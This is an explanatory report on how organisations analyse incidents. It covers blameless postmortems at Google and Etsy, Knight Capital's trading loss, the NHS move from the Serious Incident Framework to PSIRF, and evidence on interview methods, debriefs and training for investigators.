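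Most of the facilitator's skill is in asking questions. The guide takes its approach largely from the Critical Decision Method, an interview technique that Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s to find out how people make decisions. The facilitator listens for certain kinds of statement and follows each with a matching kind of question. The right-hand column below applies this to Knight.

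| When somebody mentions | The facilitator asks about | A question for Knight's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Something they noticed | The cues they picked up | What did you see on the monitoring screen when the market opened? |
| A judgement | How they reached it | How could you tell that the new code was at fault? |
| A decision | The options they considered | What else could you have tried besides removing the code? |
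| How things usually work | What normal work looks like | What do you normally do with these emails? |
| Asking for help | What prompted them to ask | At what point did you call another team, and how did you know which one? |

Allspaw and colleagues recommend asking "how" instead of "why", on the grounds that "why" tends to produce defensive or overly simple explanations. PagerDuty's *Analysis Questions* gives similar advice and also rules out "who". The rule is partly about tone. One of Etsy's sample questions, "What brought you to that decision?", asks for a reason just as "why" does, but sounds less accusatory. A chain of five whys also requires a single answer at each step, whereas someone describing how a morning went can mention several things.

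The facilitator is also supposed to ask naive questions. If an engineer says a choice was obvious, the facilitator asks the room whether it was obvious to everybody. At Knight, such questions might have been the quickest way to find out who knew that Power Peg was still on the servers.

### Google's good and bad reports

Google puts more weight on the written report. It decides in advance which events require one, such as any data loss or an outage above a certain size. According to Google, the writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as it can.

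A second Google chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, in a later book, compares an example of a bad report with the real one for the same incident. Google was retiring a rack of machines, a process that includes erasing their disks. The process failed partway through, so engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as every machine of that type. Within minutes it had erased the disks of all such machines worldwide. Google had enough spare capacity that most users did not notice, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

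The bad report blames people by name, appears four months later, goes only to the team and proposes to make humans less error-prone. The good report came out within a week. Its main features were:

- an explanation of technical terms for readers outside the team
- the effects on users, in numbers, with links to the data
- the trigger and the weaknesses in the system behind it
- for each action, an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end point that somebody can check

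"Improve monitoring" would fail the last test, but an alert when more than a set percentage of machines goes offline would pass it.

Even a good postmortem template can leave out what matters most, which is broad findings about the organisation. The study of postmortem documents in Communications of the ACM found that these were among the rarest elements in templates from across the industry. The most common were a summary, a timeline and a list of actions.

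Google and Etsy disagree about the importance of follow-up actions. Google considers a postmortem without them ineffective, whereas Etsy's guide says that producing them is not the goal and warns that a hasty fix can make new kinds of accident more likely. Honeycomb, which makes monitoring tools, went further and stopped tracking actions from its reviews. According to *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, Honeycomb engineer Paul Osman said the actions were mostly things the team was going to do anyway. The reviews had more interesting findings, such as that one person was needed every time a certain system failed and so could never take a holiday.

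Honeycomb had only about 35 engineers, who could change most things themselves. In a company the size of Google, the person who learns something from an incident is often not able to act on it, so somebody has to keep a list of what needs to be done. The software also needed a repair after the disks were erased, however much people had learned.

### Who decides what is blameless

Managers often worry that people will escape accountability if they can't be blamed. Gergely replies that accountability means taking responsibility for putting things right, which people can do without being blamed. At Etsy, an engineer who made a mistake was expected to help design the remedy and teach colleagues about it. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability".

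Blameless review works for honest mistakes but not for recklessness. Safety researchers therefore use the idea of a just culture, in which an organisation accepts honest mistakes but still disciplines people for reckless or malicious acts. James Reason suggested asking whether other people with the same training and experience might have done the same in the circumstances. If so, punishing one of them achieves little. Knight's technician would very probably pass this test, since almost anyone can miss one server in eight.

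Sidney Dekker, whose books Etsy used to train its facilitators, points out that people draw the line between an honest mistake and recklessness rather than discover it, and a manager, a colleague and a prosecutor may each draw it in a different place. Etsy relied on the people who did the work to draw it. They know best what is normal, but they may excuse a bad habit that they all share. Reason's test has the same weakness. Other Uber operators had also broken the ban on phones, so a colleague of the Tempe operator might well have behaved as she did, yet few people would call watching television at the wheel an honest mistake.

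A company also cannot make promises on behalf of a court or a regulator, as the Tempe operator's conviction shows. In Knight's case, the SEC penalised the firm but did not name the technician. This seems sensible, because the firm had chosen to trade without an automatic overall limit and could answer for that choice while its engineers spoke freely in an internal review.

Protection from punishment seems to make people report more. The best-known figures come from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 to protect pilots and air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports to its air traffic control service are said to have risen from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection was not the only reason. More reports give investigators far more near misses to study, but do not mean safer flights.

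### Does it change anything?

A company can adopt the language of blameless review without changing much else. Chris Evans, a co-founder of incident.io, which sells software for managing incidents, described "blameless buck-passing" to Gergely, in which executives demand that a failure never happen again and everyone in the meeting politely shifts the implied blame to another team. In Gergely's survey of more than 60 teams, 98.5% had a process for managing incidents, but none of the dozens of engineers he talked to was fully happy with how their company handled them. Allspaw told him that most teams cannot describe one of their own major incidents in detail and point instead to a document or a ticket. Allspaw has an interest in saying this because he now runs a consultancy that helps companies learn from incidents, but any company can easily check whether it is true of its own teams.

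There is little sound evidence on how well blameless reviews work. Google says its postmortems have led to fewer outages but gives no figures. Three years after the disks were erased, it had a similar incident, and it reports that the actions from the first postmortem greatly reduced the damage. This is encouraging, but it is one example that Google chose itself. Etsy's guide defines a successful review as one where at least one person learned something that will affect their work and at least half of those present would attend another. These criteria are easy to meet and measure participants' opinions of the meeting more than its effect on the system.

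An alternative is to count how many of the agreed actions a company completes. Google rewards engineers for completing them, because otherwise people may write postmortems and never make the repairs. But a company can complete every action and still miss the larger problem, as Knight did in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices once a trade had gone through, and added a check of the test data to a list. Two of these three actions changed how the system worked, which made them better than the reminders that hospitals often choose.

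But after the test-data loss, Knight did not ask whether any of its other systems could send bad orders to the market, and ten months later one of them, SMARS, did. The SEC criticised Knight for changing only what would prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Allspaw attributed this finding to hindsight, since anyone can pick out missed warnings afterwards. Yet it is very close to his own complaint that software companies fix the last fault and mistake this for learning.

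## Why most organisations lack the skill: English hospitals and software companies

Knight Capital repaired the exact fault behind its first loss and looked no further. National rules were meant to prevent English hospitals from doing the same. From 2010, they told the National Health Service (NHS) which incidents to investigate, how to do it and how long to take. The NHS published a replacement in 2022. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports a general consensus by then that the old rules did not actively encourage learning.

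### Sixty working days

The last version of the old rules was NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework* (2015). It applied to NHS trusts, the public organisations that run hospitals and other services, and a bad outcome usually triggered an investigation. Serious incidents included serious injury, abuse, unexpected or avoidable death, and "never events" such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. They also included anything that threatened a trust's ability to provide care or caused widespread public concern.

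The trust had two working days to tell its commissioner, the public body that paid for the care, about an incident. It then chose one of three levels of investigation. One person or a small group could handle a simple case, a complex one needed a team with specialists, and outside investigators took over if the trust could not credibly investigate itself. All three levels used root-cause analysis. The trust had 60 working days to finish an internal report, and outside investigators had six months. The commissioner then checked the report and its action plan, and could close the case before the trust had carried out all the actions.

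The framework's stated aims were sound. Investigators were to look for weaknesses in systems, avoid blame and have suitable skills and training. In the foreword, NHS England's director of patient safety asked for improvements that would prevent incidents from recurring, "rather than simply the completion of a series of tasks".

In the NHS, investigation largely became a series of tasks. For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six trusts in 2023 and 2024, while the NHS was phasing out the framework. Staff recalled that managers mostly wanted to know how many cases were open, closed or overdue, and whether each stage was marked "green". The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services, also took an interest in late reports. Families often had little part in an investigation beyond receiving the finished report.

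Investigations were triggered by harm, so what people studied depended heavily on chance. One trust had to write 44 reports on pressure ulcers in a year, and often found the same five or six contributing factors. Meanwhile, a ward could have a sudden run of falls, none of them serious enough to investigate.

The framework set deadlines to the day but gave trusts very little idea of how many investigators they needed or what skills those investigators should have. Many staff investigated on top of a full-time job. At one trust, managers nominated people with no experience of investigating and no training. These are the recollections of staff at six trusts that had volunteered for research, so they can't show how common each problem was, but earlier studies found similar problems. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues,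 2025) reviewed 19 of them. In one, 27 of 29 mental health trusts used root-cause analysis as their main method, and their investigators' training fell below the recommended standard. In another, only 28% of staff who had reported an incident heard what was done about it, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again.

### A national investigator

Politicians and regulators had noticed the problem. The House of Commons' Public Administration Select Committee recommended a national, independent body to investigate patient safety, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The committee pointed to what other safety-critical industries had gained by spending money on investigation. Mesinioti and colleagues note that a 2016 CQC review criticised investigators for involving staff and families poorly. When the NHS later asked for views on its investigations, one response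 was that trusts needed "more support, training and guidance" (*Future of NHS patient safety investigations engagement feedback*).

The new body, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), began work in 2017. It was English healthcare's closest equivalent to the NTSB, although the health department funded it and it reported to both the department and NHS England. According to HSIB's report on a pilot of local investigations, its legal duties included improving the quality of trusts' own investigations. This duty mattered because a national body can investigate only a tiny share of incidents. In Mesinioti and colleagues' study, the trusts that published figures each recorded between 8,000 and 19,000 incidents in a year.

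In October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB, under a law that also protects what people tell its investigators. A government-commissioned review in 2025 recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC, and ministers put the plan into the Health Bill. A network of patient safety managers objected that staff would be less open with an investigator who belonged to the regulator, and doubted that the legal protection would last. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's official fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), now refers to preserving HSSIB's current legal status.

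The Bill would still abolish NHS England, which wrote both sets of investigation rules, and pass most of its functions to the department, the Secretary of State and local boards. According to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), the Bill had reached the House of Lords by mid-November.

### Fewer investigations, chosen by the trust

NHS England published the replacement rules, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), in August 2022 and made them compulsory for trusts from autumn 2023.

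| | Serious Incident Framework (2015) | PSIRF (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to an investigation | An incident over a national threshold, mostly based on harm | National requirements, plus priorities in the trust's own published plan |
| Method | Root-cause analysis | A choice of responses, all meant to examine the whole system |
| Deadline | 60 working days, or six months for outsiders | Set to suit the investigation |
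| Main oversight | The commissioner | The trust's board |

NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolishes the category of "serious incident". A trust still investigates some events in depth but can choose a lighter method for others. In an after action review, the people involved discuss what they expected to happen, what did happen and what explains the difference. In a thematic analysis, the trust looks for patterns across many events. The trust with 44 pressure ulcers could now study them in a single analysis and spend the time it saved on preventing more.

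For full investigations, PSIRF recommends a framework called SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety). It has six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the physical surroundings, the organisation, and outside influences such as regulation. The investigator is supposed to work out how these affected each other. For example, a nurse's decision to skip a check might make sense only when the investigator considers the scanner, the staffing and the ward layout together.

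PSIRF also narrows the purpose of an investigation. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, investigators no longer judge whether a death was avoidable, what caused it or who was liable. They leave such matters to lawyers, managers and coroners. National standards also cover the training of people who lead reviews.

The risk is that a trust will carry out fewer investigations without making them deeper. Its board now oversees investigations that might damage its own reputation.

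### Better reports and the same recommendations

The most direct comparison so far comes from one large mental health trust. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared all seven full investigations from a year under PSIRF with seven picked at random from the 28 that the trust completed in a year under the old rules. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on each of eight questions, such as whether the investigators involved the family and whether they considered local rationality. They then graded every recommendation on a scale from the field of worker safety that resembles the VA's action hierarchy.

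| | Old framework | PSIRF |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations in a year | 28 | 7 |
| Average score per question, seven reports | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Recommendations in seven reports | 57 | 136 |
| Share in the weakest category, such as training and policies | 82% | 89% |
| Share that removed or replaced the hazard | 4% | 1% |

The reports clearly improved, and every PSIRF report got full marks for involving the people affected and for using a systems approach. Scores for avoiding blame and avoiding counterfactual reasoning also rose, but with so few reports the rise could be chance. The recommendations were no stronger than before, and the most common kind under both frameworks reminded staff of an existing policy or standard. Their number rose from about 8 per report to about 19, which is a lot for a trust that is supposed to be concentrating its efforts.

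The study is small, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. The scoring tool measures whether a report does what PSIRF asks, which favours the newer reports. All seven PSIRF cases were homicides or other non-accidental deaths, while the older ones included a medication error and an assault. The researchers who read the reports also worked for the trust.

HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025, is more critical of the investigators themselves. Staff liked the move away from blame, and some trusts had produced excellent reports. But HSSIB's teachers found that many investigators had learned systems terminology but could not apply it. They sorted facts into the six SEIPS elements and stopped there, much as a hospital team can fill in a fishbone diagram without explaining anything. Some reports described what happened in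 the section meant to explain why it happened.

HSSIB blamed a lack of practice and help. By July 2025, 21,952 people had enrolled on its introductory course and 6,598 had completed it. The course was the only training in this kind of investigation for most people who came to HSSIB's support sessions, and few had an experienced colleague to guide them afterwards. HSSIB runs the courses and interviewed only its own staff for the report, so it is likely to see training as important. But its account matches what trust staff told Mesinioti and colleagues about the previous system.

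NHS England replied that it was revising the training standards and, with HSSIB, redesigning the investigation tools. HSSIB (2026) has also published two of three planned model investigations in mental health, where staff had found the tools hardest to apply.

None of these evaluations measured whether harm to patients fell. A large research programme, the Response Study, is following PSIRF as trusts introduce it, but much of what it has published is about the old framework. Even *Powerless or Powerful*, a paper from July 2026, draws on the interviews from 2023 and 2024.

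### What Allspaw saw in software companies

John Allspaw describes similar problems in software companies, even though they have no national framework. His consultancy, Adaptive Capacity Labs, spent two years observing how companies treat their incidents, and his conference talk *Findings From The Field* (Allspaw, 2020) presents the patterns it found.

Senior managers mainly see summaries and statistics about incidents, such as how many there were in a quarter and how long they took to resolve. Suppose two outages last two hours each, one because engineers met a fault nobody had seen before and did well to solve it at all, and the other because they struggled with something a colleague could have fixed in ten minutes. Both have the same effect on the average time to resolve an incident, although a company would want to learn different things from them. According to Allspaw, managers also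 tend to read such figures as a measure of their teams' performance, and worry more about how incidents make them look than about whether the engineers are learning.

Software engineers start fixing a problem as soon as they have a plausible guess about its cause. They record the technical solution but not what made the problem hard to solve. They rarely read other teams' reports, which Allspaw thinks is reasonable because the reports aren't very useful. Some companies told him that they wrote reports mainly for senior management. Even after days of investigation, nobody may know how the incident happened, but managers find this uncomfortable, so the writer gives them a tidier explanation. Engineers do learn from each other, but mostly in conversations that aren't recorded in reports.

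These observations come from a consultancy that sells training to fix the problems it describes. Allspaw told his audience that learning from incidents takes skills "that most do not have, and by most, I mean all". Adaptive Capacity Labs makes much the same claim to potential customers on its training page, *Incident Analysis Training and Coaching*. In the talk, Allspaw doesn't say how many companies he observed or how often he saw each pattern. He ends his lists for both managers and engineers with the observation that they typically think none of this applies to them, so any disagreement from them would count as support for his view.

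The industry survey in Communications of the ACM and Gergely's interviews with engineers support Allspaw's claims about the focus on repairs and the general dissatisfaction, but neither measures how well anyone analyses an incident. Allspaw offers an easy way to test his claim that reports go unread. He dared managers to spend three months counting, without announcing it, how many people from other teams chose to read a report or attend a review.

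### Why the skill stays scarce

Many organisations expect staff to fit analysis around their main jobs. A nurse or engineer who investigates one incident a year gets little practice, and has probably forgotten much of what she learned by the next one. NTSB investigators do the work repeatedly, alongside specialists who can correct them. Adaptive Capacity Labs maintains that nobody can do it effectively as "side work". The firm has a commercial interest in this view because it trains specialists, but the NHS evidence points the same way. HSSIB found that some trusts had set up teams of dedicated investigators, while elsewhere staff attended PSIRF courses in their own time. NHS England provided no central funding for the change, which may explain some of the difference.

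Deadlines and templates then determine how people spend what time they have. Commissioners and inspectors counted late reports because that was much easier than judging whether an investigator understood why a tired doctor misread a chart, so trusts made sure few reports were late. Removing the 60-day limit has helped less than one might hope. Investigators under PSIRF still often have no time for interviews and rely on written statements, which give them no chance to ask follow-up questions. The hurried list of repairs at the end of a software postmortem has a similar cause.

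Legal and reputational pressure affects which incidents get the best investigators. One senior manager told Mesinioti and colleagues that if a case involved serious failings, an aggrieved family and a difficult inquest, "I'd put my best investigator on that case". This is humane and sensible, but it sends the most skilled investigator where the trust is most exposed, which may not be where there is most to learn. PSIRF has not removed the problem. HSSIB reports that a coroner's likely expectations can influence whether a trust carries out a full investigation, even though PSIRF leaves the cause of death to the coroner.

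Organisations also reward people who get things working again. The best-known account of this is Tucker and Edmondson's 2003 research on hospital nurses, who usually worked around missing supplies or information so they could keep caring for the patient, and seldom got anyone to deal with the cause. A nurse who borrows linen from the next ward helps her patient and earns her colleagues' respect, but if she stops to find out why the linen keeps running out, her patient waits. Engineers who jump to a fix are in a similar position, since customers notice a repair more than an outage that was prevented. People who work this way for years become very good at repair but get little practice at analysis.

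Finally, investigators choose recommendations they think somebody will accept. Lundberg and colleagues found in 2010 that recommendations depend on more than the causes of an incident. Challinor and colleagues cite earlier criticism that root-cause analyses in mental healthcare concentrated on "what is possible rather than what is needed". An investigator who knows there is no money for more staff will probably recommend a training session. After a few years of this, she has had little practice at designing more effective recommendations.

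### Skill, or the power to act?

Hospitals may already know what is wrong but lack the money or authority to fix it. *Mind the implementation gap* (2022), a report by the charity Patient Safety Learning, makes a similar argument. It describes a gap between what is known to improve safety and what happens in practice in six areas, including public inquiries and incident reports. If so, better investigators would mainly produce better accounts of problems that nobody fixes.

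This seems right for pressure ulcers, since by the 44th report the trust did not need a more perceptive analyst. A manager at another trust told Mesinioti and colleagues that her division had neither the resources nor the capacity to make changes, and described a list of 20 actions, many of which nobody had acted on. The comparison at the mental health trust also fits. Investigators there wrote much better reports under PSIRF, but none of their 136 recommendations was to change staffing levels, the building or what commissioners paid for. The 57 older recommendations had included two of each.

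That result has other possible explanations, though. Designing a remedy is a separate skill from analysing an incident, and a course on analysis may not teach it. Hazards in mental healthcare are also harder to remove than a spare lens in an operating room, because so much depends on clinicians' judgement and on what the patient decides to do.

Lack of money doesn't explain the cataract case that Peerally and colleagues described either, since keeping the second lens out of the room would probably have cost the hospital almost nothing. It also doesn't explain the PSIRF reports that described what happened but not why. The manager who saved her best investigator for the hardest cases evidently thought they took more than conscientiousness and a template.

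The two shortages are also hard to separate, because developing skill takes money. If a trust can't release a nurse from her ward for three days of interviews, the result is a shallow report, even though the underlying problem is staffing. A trust can still find out which shortage is worse for a particular kind of incident by reading its last few reports on incidents of that kind. If they all give the same convincing explanation, another investigation is a waste of time, and under PSIRF the trust is often free to skip it and work on the remedy instead. If none of them explains why sensible people did what they did, the trust needs a better investigator before it spends anything on a remedy.

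## How incident analysts are trained and whether training works

Adaptive Capacity Labs, John Allspaw's consultancy, maintains that people can learn the skills of incident analysis and improve them with practice. Several organisations teach these skills, but researchers have tested very little of the teaching. The best evidence comes from studies of short debriefs after a task and of lessons about investigators' bias.

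### Six skills in an 18-minute outage

An invented outage shows what a learner has to practise. A company that sells train tickets releases a discount feature one afternoon. At 18:04 card payments begin to fail. The engineer on call restarts the payment service at 18:09 and payments work again, but at 18:13 they fail again. At 18:16 a colleague asks in the chat whether the card company is down again. The engineer switches off the discounts at 18:20, and two minutes later payments recover. The discount feature had been opening database connections without closing them, until none were left for payments.

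A typical template would have fields for the cause, the duration and an action, such as limiting how many connections a feature can open. The completed report would be accurate, but it would leave out how the engineer found the fault so quickly and whether anyone else on the rota could have.

The analyst begins by reconstructing the event. Adaptive Capacity Labs teaches learners to find the relevant data and to analyse chat and audio transcripts from the response. The server logs might use universal time, for example, while the chat uses British Summer Time, which is an hour ahead. Chat timestamps also show when people typed a thought, which may be several minutes after they had it. Two learners could practise by building separate timelines of the same past incident and comparing them.

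Next, the analyst has to spot the decisions that mattered, some of which leave no trace. The log shows that the engineer restarted the service, but the analyst has to interview her to learn that she decided against ringing the card company.

Once the interviews are done, the analyst looks for themes, the issues that determined what people paid attention to and what they did. Surfing Complexity compares this work to a case study, because the analyst combines interviews, chat, performance data and code. One theme might be that only two engineers on the rota know where to find the graph of database connections, and both once worked on the database team.

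Leading the group review takes some courage. Training from Adaptive Capacity Labs covers discussions that go off track, people who react strongly, and "naming elephants in the room". At the ticket company, the marketing director may have insisted on releasing the discounts just before the busiest hour of the week, and the analyst may have to raise that decision with him in the room.

Finally, the analyst has to write for people who weren't there. A reader in the finance department needs to know what a database connection is, and a reader on another software team needs enough detail to check for the same fault. Word choice matters too. *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018), an experiment on the language and framing of accident reports, starts from the view that how a writer describes the past can strongly influence how readers interpret it.

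### Interviewing with the critical decision method

Of these six skills, interviewing has the best-documented technique, the critical decision method, which Etsy's facilitators borrowed for their group reviews. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, he and two colleagues developed it in 1988 while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as an extension of a 1954 interview technique. They added questions that bring out expertise, such as what cues a person noticed, how she told similar situations apart and what she considered typical. Researchers have since used the method with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and programmers who are expert at debugging.

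The method is useful because skilled people often can't explain their skill when asked directly. If an analyst asks the engineer why she switched off the discounts, she may say it was just experience. The analyst therefore goes through the incident with her several times, usually four, and looks for something different on each pass, or sweep.

In the first sweep, the interviewer helps the engineer choose an incident in which her own judgement made a difference. The interviewer then says something like, "Take me through the evening, starting from when you first thought something was wrong," and listens without interrupting. Afterwards, the interviewer tells the story back to the engineer so that she can correct it and add to it, since people often remember more when they hear their own account from somebody else.

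In the second sweep, the interviewer builds a timeline, compares it with the logs and looks for decision points, which are moments when the engineer's understanding changed or when she could have acted differently. A useful question would be "You restarted the service at 18:09 and switched off the discounts at 18:20. What were you thinking in between?" She replies that by 18:15 she had stopped suspecting the payment service. The log contains no event at 18:15, so the analyst could not have found this decision point without her.

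The third sweep, often called deepening, takes up most of the interview. The interviewer returns to each decision point and asks what lay behind it. For the decision to switch off the discounts, the questions and answers might be these:

| What the interviewer wants to know | Question | Engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you notice when payments failed again? | They failed a few at a time, then all of them. |
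| Experience | Did that remind you of anything? | Yes, an outage two years ago, when I was on the database team. |
| Information | Where did you look next? | At the graph of database connections, which isn't on the on-call screen. |
| Options | What else did you consider doing? | Undoing the whole release, but it also corrected some wrong fares. |
| Confidence | How sure were you? | Not very, but I could switch the discounts back on in seconds. |

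In the fourth sweep, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as "What if somebody in their first month had been on call?" The engineer thinks a newcomer would have kept restarting the service or spent half an hour on the phone to the card company. The interviewer asks this to find out what the engineer knows that a newcomer doesn't. Allspaw criticised the SEC for using this kind of counterfactual differently, to explain what Knight Capital's staff did.

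After an hour or two, the analyst knows that the most useful graph was missing from the on-call screen and that the quick recovery depended on one engineer's experience in a previous job. The company can add the graph and ask the engineer to teach the others the pattern she recognised, neither of which would have been suggested by filling in the template.

The method relies on memory, which is a weakness. The engineer now knows that the discounts were to blame, and like Fischhoff's students she may believe she saw it coming. The interviewer can partly check her account against system records. If the system recorded her opening the connection graph at 18:15, before her colleague mentioned the card company, her account is more believable. The method also brings out only what the interviewee knows. The engineer doesn't know why marketing wanted the release that day, so the analyst has to ask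 marketing.

### From two days to two years

Training programmes differ in who they are for and how much practice they offer. Two that have had some influence in software are the STELLA workshop and a master's degree in human factors and system safety at Lund University in Sweden, whose graduates include Allspaw. At STELLA, held in New York in 2017, the safety researcher David Woods and his colleagues met engineers from IBM, Etsy and the stock exchange IEX to study anomalies in the companies' own software.

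| Programme | Who learns | Length | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Capacity Labs | People a company has chosen as its analysts | Workshops at the start and end, with coached incidents in between | Analysing real incidents and leading the reviews |
| Etsy's guide (2016) | Engineers who lead reviews | Self-study | Sample questions, then practice in one-hour meetings |
| STELLA (2017) | Experienced engineers and researchers | A few days | Discussing real outages |
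| Lund master's degree | Working professionals from many industries | Two years, part-time | Reading, seminars and a thesis |
| NHS England's standards for PSIRF (2022) | Staff who lead reviews in hospitals | At least two days | A course, then at least two reviews a year |
| Google's Wheel of Misfortune | Engineers who go on call | A single session | Acting out a past outage |

Adaptive Capacity Labs' training programme comes closest to an apprenticeship, which is also largely how NTSB investigators learn. Between workshops, participants investigate incidents at their own company under the guidance of the firm's principals and criticise their own performance. This should address the main problem HSSIB found among hospital investigators, which was that they had no experienced person to help them after their course. The firm advertises the programme with a participant's remark that it was like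 "seeing in color for the first time", but it publishes no measurements of what participants can do afterwards.

The NHS requirement of two reviews a year is sensible as a minimum, but few people would become good interviewers with so little practice. Lund's two-year degree gives students far more time and theory, but hardly any hospital or software company could send all its reviewers on it. STELLA was as much a research project as a course, and those who attended were already experts.

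Google's exercise trains people to respond to incidents more than to analyse them. One engineer plays the person on call, and a colleague who knows the original outage describes what the systems would show after each step the engineer takes. It could still be excellent preparation for an analyst, because someone who has followed a wrong theory during the exercise will probably be slower to write that a real responder should have noticed the right one.

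In IT Revolution's *Incident Analysis* (2021), Nora Jones, the founder of Jeli, suggests that companies wanting to start smaller practise on low-profile incidents that caused little distress, and give people a couple of weeks to study one alongside their normal work. Adaptive Capacity Labs rejects this kind of side work, but it is probably fine for learning the basics. Like Etsy, Jones wants investigators who had no part in the incident, and she adds that they will learn about a system they may not know. Good cases to practise on include near misses, incidents involving teams that had never worked together, and trivial faults that keep recurring, such as expired security certificates. Jeli also sold a workshop with two invented incidents, so that beginners could make mistakes without hurting a colleague.

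### What the debriefing studies measured

None of these programmes has published a controlled test of its graduates' investigations. The strongest related research is on after-action reviews, also called debriefs. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 31 studies, with 46 separate samples and 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, aimed to improve rather than evaluate, discussed specific events, and used more than one source of information.

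On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which matches a rise in rank of about 25 percentage points. The average team that debriefs would do better than about 75% of teams that don't, instead of 50%. It does not mean that people made a quarter fewer mistakes. The effect is still large for discussions that lasted 18 minutes on average.

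The average effect falls to 0.54 without three studies with unusually large results, and it was 0.58 in studies that measured performance objectively. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some teams that debriefed might have done better anyway. In 40 of the 46 samples, people performed simulated tasks. The effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.56, in the six samples from real settings.

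The result most relevant to training analysts is that debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without. Only two samples had no facilitator, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show how much training a facilitator needs.

A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found an even larger average effect of 0.79, as Muñoz (2022) notes. It covered 61 studies and included several measures of training success, not just task performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that video and similar aids made little difference, whereas Keiser and Arthur found that objective records of the performance consistently helped. This disagreement matters to incident analysts who have to choose between memories and logs.

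Most debriefs focus on what went wrong. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether people learn more if they review their successes too. They studied 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit who were learning to navigate on foot without looking at a map. After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with each soldier individually. In one company the commanders asked only about failures, as usual. In the other, they also asked about the decisions behind the successful parts of the route.

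Both companies improved during the week, but the one that reviewed successes improved faster. The type of review accounted for about 5% of the variation in the soldiers' progress (η² = 0.049), and the result was borderline statistically significant. The army would not let the researchers assign soldiers individually, so each whole company used one method. Another difference between the companies, such as better commanders in one, could therefore explain the result. The army also refused to have a group with no reviews, so the experiment cannot show how much soldiers learn from reviews compared with having none.

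Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest how the method might work. Before the experiment, soldiers in both companies named more causes, and more connections between them, when explaining their failures than when explaining their successes. The gap closed gradually over the following weeks. At the ticket company, reviewing successes as well as failures would mean asking both how the engineer found the fault in 16 minutes and why payments failed.

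The commanders had at least eight years' experience of such reviews, as soldiers and then as commanders, but the unit's reviews usually dealt only with failures. Ellis and Davidi taught them the new method in a workshop four days before the second week of training, and Davidi then watched every review to make sure they followed it. This suggests that a short workshop can change the questions people ask, at least when someone observes the reviews.

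The debriefing studies are good evidence for spending 18 minutes talking after a task, but they provide little evidence about two-week investigations. In most of these studies, people did a task, discussed it, and soon did the same or a similar task again, so the researchers could measure whether they improved. A medical team that debriefs after a simulated cardiac arrest may well handle the next one faster, but that doesn't show the team could find out why a hospital's defibrillators keep running out of charge, persuade the purchasing department to talk about it, or design a remedy. An investigator usually examines an event that may not recur for years, and most of the people who need the findings were not there.

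### A lesson about tunnel vision

MacLean's dissertation, *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (2010), came much closer to testing investigation itself. It deals with workplace accidents and tunnel vision, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an early theory and overlook the rest. It led to a journal article, *Investigating Industrial Investigation* by MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013).

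She first surveyed 169 Canadian investigators. They usually knew the workers and equipment involved before an investigation started, and thought this mostly helped them to collect and interpret evidence. To test this, she gave 39 professional investigators an account of an invented accident involving a worker and a tyre. Before reading it, some learned from a safety report that the worker had an unsafe record, and the others learned that the tyre did, though neither record was evidence of what had caused this accident.

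Some of the investigators, chosen at random, also received a short lesson on tunnel vision. It explained what tunnel vision is and how it can distort an investigation, gave examples, and asked them to consider other explanations. Everyone then divided 100% of the cause between the worker, the tyre and other factors. They did so again after reading two more pieces of evidence, one pointing to the worker and the other to the tyre. MacLean had written the material to implicate the worker and the tyre equally.

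Among investigators who did not take the lesson, those who had read about an unsafe worker blamed the worker far more than the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre blamed the two about equally, perhaps because the report offset a general tendency to blame people. Investigators who took the lesson showed no significant difference in how much they blamed the worker and the tyre, and the safety reports had no significant influence on them. They also attributed 33% of the cause to other factors, compared with 19% among those without the lesson, and wanted more information before deciding. The lesson had a fairly large effect on how the reports biased investigators (partial η² = 0.23).

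The lesson did not teach everything it was meant to. Investigators who took it did not suggest significantly more explanations than those who had not. Both groups tended to think that each of the two new pieces of evidence slightly supported their original theory, although the two pieces pointed in different directions. They also thought the safety report had slightly helped them.

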